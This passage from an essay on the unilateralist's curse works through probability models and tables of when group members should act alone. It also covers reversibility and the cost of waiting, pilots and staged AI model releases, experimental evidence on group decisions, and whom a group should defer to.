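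| Scientists | How often each publishes on a favourable impression | Harmful paper published: all follow impressions | Harmful paper published: all randomise | Harmful paper published: majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 58% | 44% | 16% |
| 5 | 43% | 76% | 43% | 10% |
| 15 | 15% | 99% | 43% | 2% |
| 51 | 4% | almost 100% | 42% | under 0.1% |

In the group of 51, each scientist holds back about 24 of every 25 times that publishing seems good, and a harmful paper still gets out 42% of the time. The extra restraint only offsets the larger number of people who could publish. With that restraint, a good paper also goes unpublished about 19% of the time.

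Randomising looks even worse when compared with leaving the decision to one scientist. Counting both kinds of mistake, fifteen scientists who randomise get the decision wrong about 30% of the time. Any one of them, deciding alone on her own impression, would be wrong 25% of the time, and a majority vote would be wrong about 2% of the time. So when people can meet or vote, an invoker who asks only for private restraint is asking each person to give up a great deal for rather poor protection of the group.

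Large groups do badly here, though they did well in the earlier bell-curve model, because here there is a limit to how strong one person's evidence can be. *A Bayesian model of voting in juries* shows that a jury's chance of a mistaken judgment shrinks to zero as the jury grows, except where the verdict must be unanimous and the strength of each juror's evidence is limited. The bell-curve model has no such limit, so if an initiative is good and enough people look at it, somebody will get an estimate high enough to outweigh everyone else's silence. But an impression that is right 75% of the time can never favour a paper by more than three to one, and no scientist in the group can have anything better. This is a reason to ask a proposer what kind of evidence she has. Results from a large trial might justify going ahead against many silent colleagues, while a hunch almost never would, however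 sincerely she holds it.

Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that when identical agents cannot communicate, the best strategy they can all share is always an equilibrium. If that strategy involves randomising, however, one agent can change her own probabilities without changing the expected result. Once fourteen scientists are publishing on only 15% of their favourable impressions, the fifteenth does no expected harm by publishing on all of hers. If all fifteen do this, they are back at 99%. The restraint is therefore useful as a rule for the group, but an invoker can't show that one proposer did damage merely by pointing out that she broke it. Armstrong also thinks it plausible that agents would do better if they could take different roles, and the lone decision-maker's 25% supports this.

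All of this assumes that the people involved don't talk to each other. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to the jury model and finds general conditions under which jurors can vote as they see the case. Under those conditions, a unanimity rule produces fewer errors than any other. People in a real dispute over the curse are usually talking already, since one of them has just invoked it. They therefore have little reason to settle for a strategy designed for people who can't communicate.

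### When the demand is "never"

People who invoke the curse seldom ask a proposer to be 76% sure, and more often ask her not to act at all. In the post's model, the curse alone can't justify asking everyone to hold back. If a scientist's impression is reliable enough that she would be right to act on it if she were the only person able to publish, r is above zero however large the group is. A rule that everyone stay silent would undermine itself, for the reason already given.

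High stakes can justify never publishing, but they then justify it for a lone scientist too. If wrongly publishing is nine times as bad as wrongly keeping quiet, she needs to be more than 90% sure, so an impression that is right 75% of the time is not enough even if nobody else has heard of the paper. In that case the invoker should argue about the size of the harm, because the number of people doesn't decide the matter. Between these extremes, the stakes and the size of the group together can justify much more caution, though not a ban. If wrongly publishing is a little over twice as bad, a lone scientist needs to be 70% sure, so her 75% impression is enough to publish. In a group of fifteen, each scientist should publish on only about 3.5% of favourable impressions, and about two thirds of good papers never appear.

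Telling a particular person "never" can also be reasonable if it is someone else's job to decide. Whoever invokes the curse should then be able to say whose job it is.

The case for a near-ban is strongest when the others have actually declined and the proposer knows how they decided. The eleventh foundation was in this position, with about three real refusals against it, so it didn't have to imagine the decisive case. How much those refusals should have worried it depends on the bar the other funders used.

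If each of the three would have funded anything it judged to do more good than harm, their refusals mean that all three estimates were below zero. In the bell-curve model, the foundation should then go ahead only if its own estimate is above about 2.5, which makes it 96% sure, on its own evidence, that the project does more good than harm. If the three had already raised their bar to 1 to allow for the curse, the foundation needs an estimate of 1, or 76% confidence. If money was so short that they funded only projects they put above 2, a refusal is little evidence against the project, and 58% confidence is enough.

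The invoker's original claim would have needed ten independent refusals from funders who back anything better than nothing. By the same calculation, those refusals would raise the bar to about 8, and an estimate that high practically never occurs in this model, so they would settle the matter. To find out which kind of refusal it is facing, the foundation can ask the funders who declined whether they thought the project would do harm, or thought it was good but had better uses for the money.

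## Ask whether the act can be undone and what waiting costs

If some of the funders who declined expected the project to do harm, the eleventh foundation should also ask whether anyone could undo that harm. Bostrom and colleagues chose examples of the curse that are probably irreversible, but they write that the problem persists in a milder form when people can undo the act. Undoing a mistake takes resources, harm may occur before anyone notices, and agents who disagree may keep reversing each other's work.

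All of this can happen even with an edit to a shared document, which is easy to undo. Suppose any of six volunteers can change an online first-aid guide, and one of them wrongly raises a recommended dose. Restoring the old text takes a minute, but somebody has to find the error first, and readers may already have followed the advice. If the volunteer still believes in her change, she may make it again the next day.

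In *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, a paper on strategy for the effective altruism movement, Schubert and Garfinkel (2017) treat irreversibility and the unilateralist's curse as separate problems. A member who can veto an offer that will stay open is in a unilateralist situation, but the veto is reversible because the group can accept the offer later. Growing a movement is hard to reverse, but one organisation probably can't do it if the others resist. The two problems compound when a small group can do lasting damage to everyone, for instance by giving up the honesty that the whole movement's reputation depends on.

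A weaker version of the reply is easier to defend. If people can easily undo an act, a mistake does less harm, so the proposer owes the others less caution. A commenter on Hornbein's post similarly wrote that people must guard against the curse more strongly as technology's effects become harder to reverse. According to *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, opportunities to act alone can even be beneficial overall when the downsides are fairly minor and easy to reverse.

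### How far a recoverable loss lowers the bar

Suppose that any of fifteen charities in a city could open a helpline. The helpline is equally likely to help people or to draw them away from better services, and each charity has a 75% chance of judging correctly which it would do. Opening the helpline has a value of 100 if it helps and −100 if it harms.

Now suppose that closing a harmful helpline would recover 80% of the loss, leaving a cost of 20. If p is the chance that the helpline would do good, opening it is worthwhile when

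100p > 20(1 − p),

which means that a lone charity needs p to be above 1/6, or about 17%, instead of 50%. The table applies the model from *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* to both versions. With a permanent loss, the percentages are the same as for the fifteen scientists.

| | Loss is permanent | 80% of the loss is recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| How sure a lone charity must be | 50% | 17% |
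| Favourable impressions each of the fifteen should act on | 15% | 32% |
| Chance that a harmful helpline opens | 43% | 72% |
| Chance that a good helpline never opens | 18% | 2% |
| Average cost of mistakes if all act on every favourable impression | 49 | 10 |
| Average cost of mistakes if all hold back as the model recommends | 30 | 8 |

If the loss is recoverable, a lone charity should open the helpline even if its impression is unfavourable, because the helpline still has a 25% chance of doing good. But each of the fifteen charities should act on only about a third of its favourable impressions. The curse therefore applies to reversible acts too, and still warrants a good deal of restraint.

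That restraint, though, saves only about 2 points per helpline when most of the loss is recoverable, compared with about 19 when the loss is permanent. Someone who invokes the curse against a reversible project may be right that it applies and still be delaying the project for very little benefit.

The proposer has to show that the 80% is realistic. Being able to close the helpline recovers nothing if nobody realises it is doing harm. If someone would notice only half the time, the expected loss rises from 20 to 60. A lone charity would then need to be 37.5% sure, and each of the fifteen should act on about 21% of its favourable impressions.

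### What people can take back

Schubert and Garfinkel define the reversibility of a decision as one divided by the direct cost of undoing it. If someone has built on a national park, this cost includes demolishing the buildings, replanting the trees and bringing in animals. A decision that would cost $1 million to undo is ten times as reversible as one that would cost $10 million. The definition leaves out any harm that occurs before the restoration, so a proposer needs to estimate that as well.

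Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, also suggests asking what it would cost to reverse an effect, instead of sorting effects into reversible and irreversible. He adds that a loss must be serious as well as permanent to justify special precautions, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too. Some losses, such as the extinction of a species, are hard to put on a scale. It would make little sense to call an extinction 80% recoverable, because money can't replace what made the species distinctive.

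In disputes over the curse, people often stand to lose secrecy, attention or trust. Published information is especially hard to take back, because copies survive and readers can't unlearn it. But the lasting effect of publishing also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a rival was going to release the same result next month, the proposer has brought its release forward by a month, but it may be decades if everyone else who had the result meant to keep it private.

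Drawing public attention to an issue is easier to undo. MichaelA (2023), in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, imagines campaigners who bring an issue to politicians' notice and later decide this was a mistake. If they stop campaigning, other priorities may gradually push the issue aside. MichaelA expects this fading to undo more than any active effort would, partly because active efforts might require misleading people. But a bad first impression may outlast the attention. The essay on digital minds warns that campaigning too early could provoke a reaction that makes later efforts harder.

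Schubert and Garfinkel observe that reputations are easier to destroy than to build. An organisation that has deceived people can't recover their trust just by resuming honesty. Damaged working relationships are similarly hard to repair, because the other side has to cooperate. A proposer who says she can always apologise to a government department afterwards is predicting how the department will react, and people who have worked with it may be able to predict that more accurately.

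Policy changes can last for generations. In *How long do policy changes matter?*, Freitas-Groff studied more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly approved or rejected since 1900. Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. Someone who forces an early vote on a poorly drafted law therefore can't assume that legislators will soon fix it.

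People often can't tell in advance how reversible a step is. Schubert and Garfinkel point out that a group usually hasn't taken its hardest-to-reverse steps before, so it knows least about the steps it most needs to get right. This is a reason for caution even when only one person could act.

### What waiting is worth

Option value is the expected value of having a choice available. Sunstein illustrates it with a 1974 argument by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher about whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. If the authorities preserve the forest, they can still allow logging later, but they can't get the forest back once it is cleared. While they are unsure of the costs and benefits, it is worth giving something up to keep the choice open.

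Keeping the choice open can take persistence, because a group that has refused an irreversible step many times can still lose the choice by taking it once. Schubert and Garfinkel show that if the yearly chance of taking the step never falls below some minimum above zero, a group that lasts long enough will almost certainly take it. At 3% a year, the cumulative chance reaches 78% within fifty years.

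But MichaelA argues that waiting can be better than acting now only if people expect to make a better-informed decision later or expect the act to become more beneficial. If neither is likely, they will face the same choice later with the same evidence and will have lost the benefits of acting sooner.

Suppose a proposer is 60% sure that her project is good, and it would again gain or lose 100. If the loss would be permanent, acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20 on average. If she waits for a study that will settle the question, she can go ahead only if the project is good, which is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 on average, minus whatever benefit is lost to the delay. Waiting is better unless the delay destroys more than two thirds of the project's benefit.

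If she could recover 80% of the loss, acting now would be worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 = 52. She should then wait only if the delay would destroy less than about 13% of the benefit. In either case, she shouldn't wait for a study that wouldn't change her mind.

### What waiting costs

A proposer who agrees to wait may lose the chance to act, though people who ask for delay often say that she can always act later. A charity that misses the deadline for comments on a draft law may not get another chance for ten years. Even if the opportunity remains, the benefits that would have come in the meantime are lost. Sunstein gives the example of an oil project that starts five years late, and argues that people often face irreversible losses on all sides of a decision.

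Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, puts both sides into one model. A society can adopt a pollution policy now, or wait ten years to learn how costly the pollution is and then decide. The policy costs an unrecoverable $2 billion, while the pollution slowly clears by itself. With Pindyck's illustrative figures, adopting the policy now is worth $500 million more than never adopting it, but waiting is worth $87 million more than adopting it now.

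Small changes reverse the result. If the pollution clears half as fast, so that the damage lasts longer, adopting the policy now beats waiting by $162 million. If the pollution clears at the original rate but the society could recover 90% of the policy's cost by abandoning it later, adopting it now beats waiting by $98 million. Someone who invokes the curse by pointing only to the permanence of the proposed act therefore overlooks the permanent losses from waiting, which can make acting now the better choice.

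Freitas-Groff's findings apply to missed opportunities too, since a good policy that narrowly fails is often still not in place decades later. But some defeats can be partly reversed. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) studied local votes on land conservation in the United States in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*. After a narrow defeat, municipalities on average held about 0.5 more referendums than they otherwise would have, and passed about 0.28 more. If the measures were of similar value, later votes recovered a little over a quarter of the loss.

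The essay on digital minds describes a case with lasting harm on both sides. If campaigners bring the treatment of AI systems into national politics later, when the science is further along, the resulting policies will probably be better. But they may come too late to prevent widespread mistreatment. Nobody can settle that dispute by calling one side cautious. The two sides need to estimate how much the science will improve, how soon, and how much mistreatment could occur before then. (They should also ask who would bear the cost of the delay, which is often somebody other than the person recommending it.)

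### Turning a refusal into a limited delay

Someone who invokes the curse because they fear an irreversible mistake can often ask for less than abandoning the plan. MichaelA suggests a pilot, which has less potential benefit but is also less risky or easier to reverse. Schubert and Garfinkel likewise recommend spending more on research and small-scale testing when a strategy would be hard to reverse. A charity unsure about a national advertising campaign could run it in one town first.

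A small trial is safe only if it stays small. Bostrom and colleagues recount how Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported one or two dozen rabbits from England in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Before agreeing to a pilot, both sides should ask whether it involves anything that could spread, such as an organism, a rumour or a computer file.

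Another approach is to start with the most reversible steps. A company that lets people use an AI model through its own servers can withdraw access if something goes wrong. If it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, anyone can keep a copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats releasing the weights as irrevocable, and describes how developers and defenders can monitor uptake at each step when developers open access gradually. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed publishing research papers first, then offering access through a company's interface, and releasing the weights last, once developers understand the model's safety better. This order lets the proposer start at once, and the only remaining dispute is when she may take the next step.

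Sometimes a full pause is necessary, but it can be temporary. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where they broadly agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues present this as an example of a group lifting the curse by creating a new procedure for deciding. The pause was useful because the scientists had a specific task to complete before it ended.

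Secrecy can also allow time for a specific task. In a joint statement in December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they will not publish their methods. They plan to move their own systems to newer standards, which don't share the weaknesses, in the first half of 2027.

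Delay helps because each system that moves in the meantime reduces the damage publication could do. But it also leaves outside experts with less information for judging which systems to replace first. And since two companies found the weaknesses separately, others may find them too, which limits how long secrecy can protect anyone. The case for withholding the methods therefore needs to be reassessed as the repairs proceed.

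Someone who invokes the curse to ask for a delay should be able to say what the group expects to learn or finish, by what date, and what will happen if people still disagree then. The eleventh foundation could propose such terms itself. It might pay for the project's first six months, have an outsider look for the harm that the other funders feared, and commit the rest of the money only if the outsider doesn't find it.

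## Find out which way the group already errs

A pilot and an outside check are sensible terms for the eleventh foundation if funders in its field tend to back too many bad projects. If they already reject good ones for fear of looking foolish, another hurdle will probably do more harm than good. You can't tell from the basic model which of these is true, because its agents don't fear blame or habitually defer to others. Bostrom and colleagues accept this limit. They consider the case for their principle decisive only where the curse is stronger than any existing pressure against acting alone.

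### One request, four groups

In the bell-curve model, a group of four does best when each member acts only on an estimate above 1. Suppose custom or fear of blame has already led the members to set some bar for acting, and someone then invokes the curse and asks them to raise it by 1. The table shows the effect of that request. Its last column gives the group's average score across every initiative it considers, including those it leaves alone. A group that never made a mistake would score 0.40.

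| Bar the members use | Someone carries out a bad initiative (value −1) | Everyone passes up a good one (value +1) | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.06% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 9% | 6% | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 50% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 91% | 0.09 |

Members who start with no bar gain a good deal by agreeing to the request. Members who already use a bar of 1 lose about as much, and those with a bar of 2 lose even more.

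The group with a bar of 2 does no better than the group with no restraint, but it looks much more responsible. It hardly ever causes harm, and nobody reports on the projects it didn't start. Someone who judges groups by their scandals will therefore admire this one and may recommend more restraint.

The group in the top row acts too often, yet it still does good on average. So even if a proposer shows that independent action has mostly turned out well in her field, that doesn't establish that people there should carry on as before. She would need to compare those results with what the group would have achieved with a higher bar for acting.

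### The test against history

Bostrom and colleagues concede that their own principle may fail that comparison. If everyone in the past had followed the principle of conformity, they write, it is "not at all clear" that the world would be better off. Much of what people now regard as progress began with dissenters who faced hostile contemporaries and institutions that tried to stop them. In the 2013 version, they go further and call the apparent verdict on Galileo embarrassing for the argument.

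Hornbein's post adds more dissenters, including Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and Ignaz Semmelweis. The curse never applied to Tubman, who led people out of slavery, or Schindler, who sheltered Jews from the Nazis, because their opponents had different goals. Semmelweis, who pressed doctors in nineteenth-century Vienna to wash their hands, is a harder case for the principle. His colleagues also wanted their patients to live and could have made the same change, and those who refused were wrong.

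Dissenters' record may look good because people remember it selectively. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may have been rarer than failures but more extreme, and so more memorable. This is a reason to distrust a list of heroes, but it doesn't show that acting alone did more harm than good. Suppose nine lone initiatives each lose 1 and the tenth succeeds. If the success is worth 5, the ten together lose 4. If it is worth 20, they gain 11. People would remember the tenth either way. The record also leaves out most of the good ideas that people talked themselves out of, because hardly anyone writes those down.

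The 2013 version also considers whether people who defied authority were lucky, since a gambler can be irrationally confident about a roll of the dice and still win. Bad bets lose in the long run, and history is long, but Bostrom and colleagues answer that the bets may have been correlated. Someone who makes a hundred separate even-money bets, each with a 40% chance of winning, has less than a 2% chance of coming out ahead. If all hundred depend on the same event, the chance is 40%. People who defied authority may in effect have shared one large bet that science and innovation would turn out well.

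That is possible, but it is a weak defence, since almost any good record could be put down to one lucky bet. A long run of good results is also some evidence that the odds were better than they looked. As calculated earlier, the bar for acting should be lower when initiatives are good on average.

The remaining explanation is the most useful for judging a present-day dispute. Past scholars may have been much too deferential to authority. If so, the curse pushed them towards acting alone while deference pushed them away from it, and the two errors partly cancelled out. Teaching them about the curse would have removed the error that was partly offsetting their deference.

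The explanations lead to different advice. If dissenters were merely lucky, people today should adopt the principle, because the luck may not continue. If the curse was offsetting too much deference, they first need to know whether people still defer too much. Bostrom and colleagues compare correcting only the curse to replacing one of two old moccasins with a new boot. A pair of new boots might be an improvement, but one boot and one moccasin are harder to walk in than the old pair.

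They suggest removing both biases at once, though they doubt this will always be possible. Someone who invokes the curse can sometimes do it within a single dispute. For example, a research director who asks her staff to be surer before publishing can also promise that nobody will lose funding for arguing for publication. If she asks for restraint while staff can still lose funding for disagreeing, she corrects only one of the biases.

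### Pressures that already hold people back

Hornbein argues that the pressures against acting alone never went away. He lists the reflex to agree with a group, which the psychologist Solomon Asch demonstrated by getting people to go along with plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines. He also lists loyalty to friends and tribe, and the punishment of dissenters, which ranges from execution and torture to lawsuits and the quiet withholding of praise, money and promotion. He thinks the most important obstacle is the difficulty of finding better ways of doing things.

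Unlike the last item, the others are real countervailing biases, because they can stop someone from carrying out an initiative that she believes, on good evidence, would help. If good ideas are hard to find, people will have fewer of them, but this doesn't make anyone too timid about the ideas she has. It may mean that fewer people are in a position to act, which weakens the curse.

Even those pressures don't always discourage acting alone. Loyalty to a small faction can push a member to do something the wider group would regret. The list shows that pressures exist, but Hornbein doesn't measure how strong they are in any particular field, so the list can't establish that they outweigh the curse.

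Bostrom and colleagues think scientists have become more willing to act alone. Before the Enlightenment, people plausibly had a strong bias against disagreeing with the Church on intellectual matters. Scientists now admire independence and win prizes for being original and first. They may have little or no bias left against acting alone, in which case the curse could be more dangerous in science than ever before.

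This account, too, is plausible but not backed by measurements. It is most convincing for publishing a striking result first, which scientific prizes reward. A young researcher may feel strong pressure to publish the genome of a virus and equally strong pressure not to publish a criticism of the professor who reviews her grants. Someone who says that scientists are too bold or too timid should say which kind of act they mean.

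### What people do when they can act alone

The agents in the basic model ignore what the others may know, which *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* calls irrational. Lewis and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether real people do the same. Besides their eight main experiments, they ran three supplementary studies with 847 participants. Lewis's curriculum vitae (2025) still lists the study as a working paper.

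People in these studies usually acted too often, because many would impose an event that looked only slightly better than the alternative. But they also disliked being the only one to blame, which sometimes stopped them from imposing an event that looked desirable.

The economic game in Experiment 5 shows how these two tendencies combine. In *Unilateralist*, Baldava rebuilt it as a computer simulation, with formulas that approximate the participants' choices. In each round, a prize is equally likely to be in box A or box B. The group must open B if at least one member chooses it, and otherwise opens A. Each member gets a private clue that points to one of the boxes, with a stated probability of being right between 51% and 100%. Before seeing the clue, each member decides how strong it must be for them to choose B.

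By Baldava's approximation, participants playing for one cent required a clue of about 76% on average, well above the 50% that would be enough for someone deciding alone. Increasing the group from three members to 43 raises their threshold by only one percentage point, while the best threshold rises from about 75% to about 96%.

The next table applies these figures, including Baldava's estimate of how much the bar varies between people, to the rules of the game.

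| Members who can choose B | Best bar | B opened wrongly, with people's usual bars | B opened wrongly, with the best bar | B wrongly left shut, with people's usual bars | B wrongly left shut, with the best bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 14% | 21% | 34% | 19% |
| 3 | 75% | 21% | 18% | 19% | 16% |
| 10 | 90% | 54% | 10% | under 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 97% | 97% | 6% | practically zero | 2% |

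The same habit can make a group too cautious or too bold, depending on its size. Two people who decide this way are too cautious and would win more often if they were bolder. Three are about as cautious as they should be, though they win somewhat less often because their bars differ. When the prize is in A, someone in a group of ten opens the wrong box more than half the time. Fifty people choose B in almost every round, so they win about as often as they would by tossing a coin.

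Raising the prize from one cent to one dollar makes people more careful, and their average bar goes up by about 4.4 points. This can't be a correction for the curse, because the prize is worth the same in either box, so the best bar doesn't change. In a group of ten, the extra care helps, and the group wrongly opens B 44% of the time instead of 54%. In a group of three, wrong openings fall from 21% to 16%, but the group misses a prize in B 27% of the time, up from 19%. The group of three has become too cautious, and warning it about the curse would make that worse.

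These percentages depend on Baldava's smoothed version of the data, especially for very small groups. Lewis and colleagues report only that fear of blame reduces excessive action in small groups that know the stakes are high. Both accounts support being most willing to accept an appeal to the curse when many people could each act with little fear of blame.

The scenario studies with professionals help answer the objection that the results only show how laypeople behave when playing for small sums. But they ask people what they would do in an imagined case. A doctor who says she would go ahead with a risky step doesn't have to face the patient's family, a hospital inquiry or a lawsuit, so her answer may understate how much fear of blame holds her back at work.

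That fear may work by lowering people's confidence. According to the Zurich Center for Neuroeconomics' *Deciding for others makes us less confident*, people trust their own judgment less when they are accountable for someone else, even if they are just as competent. A proposer in this position may say she is 70% sure when her evidence would justify 80%. If someone invoking the curse then tells her that a group of four requires 76%, she will drop a project she should have carried out. It helps to ask for her evidence as well as her confidence.

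People also get more blame for wrongly acting than for wrongly abstaining. *A Theory of Causal Responsibility Attribution* starts from the observation that people reward and punish those they see as responsible for an event. If one laboratory out of ten releases a dangerous organism, everyone knows whom to blame. If all ten fail to release a useful one, each can blame the other nine, and most of the people who would have benefited will never hear about the organism.

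### What juries and oil companies add

Older evidence on juries is somewhat more flattering. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) tested whether people voting under a unanimity rule reason about the situation in which their vote is decisive, as the doubtful juror described earlier does. Participants voted in groups of three or six, and each had a private clue that was right 70% of the time.

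If everyone reasoned perfectly, participants whose clue pointed to innocence would still vote to convict about 31% of the time in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. When they couldn't talk before voting, they did so about 36% and 48% of the time. People did allow for the decisive case, and in the small groups they did so roughly as well as the theory predicts. In the larger groups they adjusted in the right direction but not by enough, which is consistent with the box game, where the bars barely moved as the group grew.

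Experienced bidders seem to do better. In *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions* (2003), Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter compared companies' bids for the right to look for oil and gas off the US coast between 1954 and 1970 with what the tracts turned out to be worth. They found the bids largely consistent with companies allowing for the winner's curse.

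An oil company has advantages that most proposers lack. It bids many times, it eventually learns how much oil was there, and it pays for its own mistakes. A laboratory that could publish the genome of a dangerous virus may face that choice once, and might never find out whether publishing it helped a terrorist. So evidence that professionals correct for the curse is most relevant to decisions they make often and get quick feedback on, such as small grants with measurable results.

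Participants in the experiments with games and mock juries couldn't lose a grant or a promotion for acting alone, and the oil companies were independent rivals that didn't need one another's approval. The evidence therefore doesn't show how people behave in an organisation whose leaders punish dissent. Its members could be far more timid than the people in these studies, or bold only in ways their leaders like. Judging an appeal to the curse there requires looking at the group itself.

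### Placing a particular group

Abandoned projects are a good place to start, because excessive caution leaves few other traces. Suppose that the ten foundations in the earlier example dropped twenty projects over the past five years after hearing that others had doubts, and that funders abroad later paid for close equivalents of eight of them. If seven of the eight went well, the foundations were probably too cautious. If only one did, their caution was justified. Five out of eight would be weak evidence of either, since the funders abroad presumably picked the projects that looked best.

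The reasons for dropping a project matter too. Lewis, Srna and colleagues (2024) found in *Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* that people seem to underestimate their individual impact on collective problems. Someone who gives up because she thinks her contribution won't matter isn't deferring to anyone. Her group may well act too little, but protecting dissenters won't fix that, because what she needs is better evidence of what one person's effort achieves.

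A group's regrets are a second kind of evidence, provided that members name both what they did and wish they hadn't, and what they held back from and wish they had done. Even the best bar for acting lets some bad initiatives through and blocks some good ones, so a group with a sensible bar should have both kinds of regret. If its members can't recall any initiative that went wrong, they may be very skilled, but they may also be trying very little. Equal numbers of each kind suggest too much caution, because a harmful act is much easier to notice than a missed benefit.

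Close calls are more informative than the overall record. If the bar is set right, the initiatives that barely clear it should do neither good nor harm on average. A funder can check its bar by looking at the grants it approved after long hesitation. If nearly all of them did well, the bar is probably too high. If most did harm, it is too low, even if the funder's grants as a whole have an excellent record.

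When there are too few past cases, penalties can give a rough answer. Suppose that an employee who acts alone loses c if the initiative fails and gains g if it succeeds, and that nothing happens to her if she holds back. If she considers only her own interests, she will act when her confidence p satisfies

pg > (1 − p)c, or p > c / (c + g).

If a failure would hurt her three times as much as a success would help her, she needs to be 75% sure before she acts. That is close to the 76% she would need in a group of four to correct for the curse. Her employer's incentives happen to have produced the right amount of restraint already, and an appeal to the curse would make her too cautious. But if a success would help her three times as much as a failure would hurt her, she will act when she is only 25% sure, and the appeal is badly needed.

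Few people are this calculating, and penalties can be hard to see from outside. It helps to ask what happened to the last person who acted alone and failed, and to the last person who held back when acting would have helped. If everyone remembers someone being fired for acting alone and nobody can think of anyone who suffered for holding back, the group probably leans towards caution. A company that promotes whoever launches the most products, and moves them to new jobs before the complaints arrive, probably leans towards action.

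The eleventh foundation can ask the same questions about the three funders whose refusals seemed to count against the project. If their staff risk their jobs over a failed grant and never have to explain a rejection, they will have turned down many good projects too, so their refusals are weaker evidence that this one is bad. The foundation should also look at its own staff, because if they work under the same threat, they reached their favourable estimate despite having a strong reason to be cautious.

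## Ask whom the argument says to defer to, and who holds a veto

Suppose the eleventh foundation decides that funders in its field are too bold after all, and that it shouldn't rely on its own judgment alone. It still has to know whose judgment to rely on instead, and the curse doesn't settle that. A defender of the argument can count this in its favour, because an argument that doesn't specify whom to defer to can hardly be a way to keep particular people in charge.

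### Letting the tallest person decide

Bostrom and colleagues describe a rule that supports this reply. Only the tallest person able to carry out an initiative decides, and she acts if and only if she thinks its value is above zero. Height has nothing to do with judgment, but the rule removes the curse because the decision no longer falls to whoever is most optimistic. In the bell-curve model with five agents, the chance that someone carries out a bad initiative of value −1 falls from 58% to 16%.

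The mathematics gives no special standing to a director, a large donor or the person who brought up the curse. The group could defer to any member, provided the others pick her before they know what she thinks. That rules out the proposer, since everyone already knows she is in favour, and the person who brought up the curse, if she has already opposed the project.

Bostrom and colleagues don't recommend the rule, because it does nothing about the tallest person's own biases and they think few groups would accept it. The neutrality reply is still mathematically correct. Problems arise when a real group has to choose someone, because laboratories and charities don't choose who decides by height.

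### Institutions, votes and imagined votes

The paper offers three norms that a real group might adopt:

- Norm (1): defer to existing institutions, such as laws or customs, if the curse would disappear once everyone deferred to them.
- Norm (2): promote a majority vote among the people able to carry out the initiative, accept the result, and encourage others to accept it.
- Norm (3): act only if you judge that such a vote would go in favour of acting.

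Bostrom and colleagues expect that the best norm would combine several simple ones, and they don't insist on these three.

Deferring to institutions is the easiest option to put into practice, because many people already accept them. In the early 2000s, after two virus studies that some people thought would help makers of biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for material that could be misused and seek outside advice on them. The agreement had no legal force, but it may have helped counter the curse. Deferring to institutions works less well across borders. If every scientist obeys her own country's law, the country with the most favourable view of an experiment will tend to allow it, and the curse reappears among nations.

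Anyone who appeals to custom should also remember the norm's condition that universal deference to the custom would lift the curse. A custom that lets any senior member of a society stop a junior member's project fails this condition, because it produces the reverse problem, in which the most pessimistic senior member decides.

A bigger difficulty for the neutrality reply is that existing institutions already have people in charge. In 2013, Bostrom and colleagues called this norm "appealing" and wrote that it lacked the unattractive features of the tallest-decides rule. In the 2016 article, they say only that it may lack them, and concede that the norm may sometimes recommend deferring to "biased procedures or agents". Telling newcomers to defer to existing institutions means telling them to defer to whoever runs those institutions now, including anyone who is biased.

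The discussion under *Update on Effective Altruism Funds*, a 2017 post, shows how this can happen without any bad intent. EA Funds lets donors give money to managers who choose the grants. One participant cited the curse in favour of such a central fund, but called whether it was better a tricky empirical question. A commenter on *Issues with centralised grantmaking* also cites the curse in favour of central funding. But participants in the 2017 discussion also worried that a rejection from EA Funds would end a project. One of them pointed out that the manager of the movement-building fund was a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the organisation behind EA Funds, and asked whether the Centre would apply to that fund. The reply was that it might apply, but that it had no influence over what the managers recommended.

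Nothing in the discussion suggests that the manager favoured anyone. But although the curse is a reason not to let the most eager of many donors decide, it isn't by itself a reason to prefer this fund to another.

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, add a reason to be wary of relying on a single institution for long. They compare two systems for an organisation with two posts. In one, each person picks her own successor, and in the other, the person at the top picks both successors. When one person picks both, the organisation more often ends up with two competent people, but also with two incompetent ones. If the two systems perform equally well on average, a society that dislikes risk should prefer separate choices.

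Showing that a proposer would do better by deferring is a better argument for deference than pointing to who is already in charge. In a note, Bostrom and colleagues compare their norms to the philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority. On that account, one person normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying the first person's directives than by weighing those reasons herself. An invoker who wants a proposer to defer to a committee can try to meet this standard by showing, for instance, that the committee's past forecasts were better than hers, but the committee's seniority alone isn't enough.

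A majority vote depends less on the quality of any one person's judgment. It follows the group's middle estimate, so one extreme optimist or pessimist can't decide the outcome alone. It also reduces bias, unless the voters all share the same bias. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* also found that a vote does far better than even perfectly rational agents acting separately.

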